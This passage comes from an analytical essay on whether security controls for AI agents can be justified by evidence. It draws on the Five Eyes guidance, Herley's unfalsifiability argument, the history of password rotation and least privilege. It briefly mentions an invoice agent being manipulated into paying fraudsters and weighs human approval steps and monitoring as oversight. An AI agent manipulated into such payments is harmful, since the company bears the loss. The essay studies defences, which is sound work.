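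A good study of agents would be harder because serious incidents are rare. If 2% of companies without a certain control had an agent incident each year, compared with 1% of companies with it, researchers would need about 2,300 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few organisations could run a study that size, but a large vendor might. It could introduce a new limit for a random half of its customers and compare the two halves before extending the limit to everyone.

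### Can anyone refute the claim that a measure is necessary?

The agencies end the Five Eyes guidance by calling strong governance, explicit accountability, rigorous monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites". In *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that no observation can refute a claim of this form. His argument has three steps:

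1. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure, because an attack may still succeed tomorrow.
2. To say that a measure is necessary means that every system without it is insecure. To refute this, someone would have to find a system that lacks the measure and is secure.
3. By the first step, nobody can show that any system is secure, so the claim survives whatever happens.

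Suppose the company runs its invoice agent with 90-day tokens for five years. Someone who considers 15-minute tokens necessary can say the company was lucky if nobody steals a token, and can cite the theft as proof if somebody does.

A claim that a measure is sufficient is easier to refute, since one successful attack disproves it. Herley concluded that lists of security advice tend to grow because a new attack is a reason to add a measure, but no observation is a reason to remove one. His argument would lead one to expect a list of more than 100 practices with no order of priority.

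Security advice is sometimes withdrawn. For years, security staff made people change their passwords every few months. In 2010 researchers at the University of North Carolina studied the old passwords of former account holders and found that people often changed them in predictable ways. With the old password, they could guess the new one within five attempts for about 17% of the accounts. In 2017 NIST advised organisations to stop requiring routine changes. The researchers had measured how much protection the rule gave, so organisations could weigh that against the trouble it caused. They hadn't shown that any account was secure without it.

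The same approach could work for agents. The rule "every payment needs a person's approval" is hard to disprove, but a company could use planted false invoices to test the claim that "a clerk who sees the order beside the invoice stops 80% of false payments." A company with limited time could ask for a testable claim like this before it adopts an expensive measure.

The agencies respond to the demand for evidence by treating AI security as part of ordinary cyber security, where organisations can apply "proven principles" instead of starting from nothing. Least privilege has been a standard principle since the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described it in 1975. A limit that the supplier database enforces holds even when someone manipulates the invoice agent, so the company can rely on it without a survey of other firms. Waiting for outcome data would also mean learning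 from other companies' losses, as website owners did with SQL injection.

This reply is convincing for limits that ordinary software enforces, but weaker for measures that depend on how people or models behave, such as approval requests, trust scores or agents that check one another. The agencies warn that governance mechanisms designed for people don't always work for agents. Even where the principle carries over, it doesn't show how much a company should spend on applying it.

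Some practitioners question whether more controls are the right response. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that most security professionals respond to advice to contain the damage by adding another gate or approval step. He thinks this cannot work well because an agent generates its behaviour afresh each time it runs, so nobody can approve that behaviour in advance. He prefers systems that notice a failure quickly, find its cause and adapt. That approach suits failures a company can survive and learn from, such as a mislabelled email, but it may detect a payment to a fraudster only after the money is gone.
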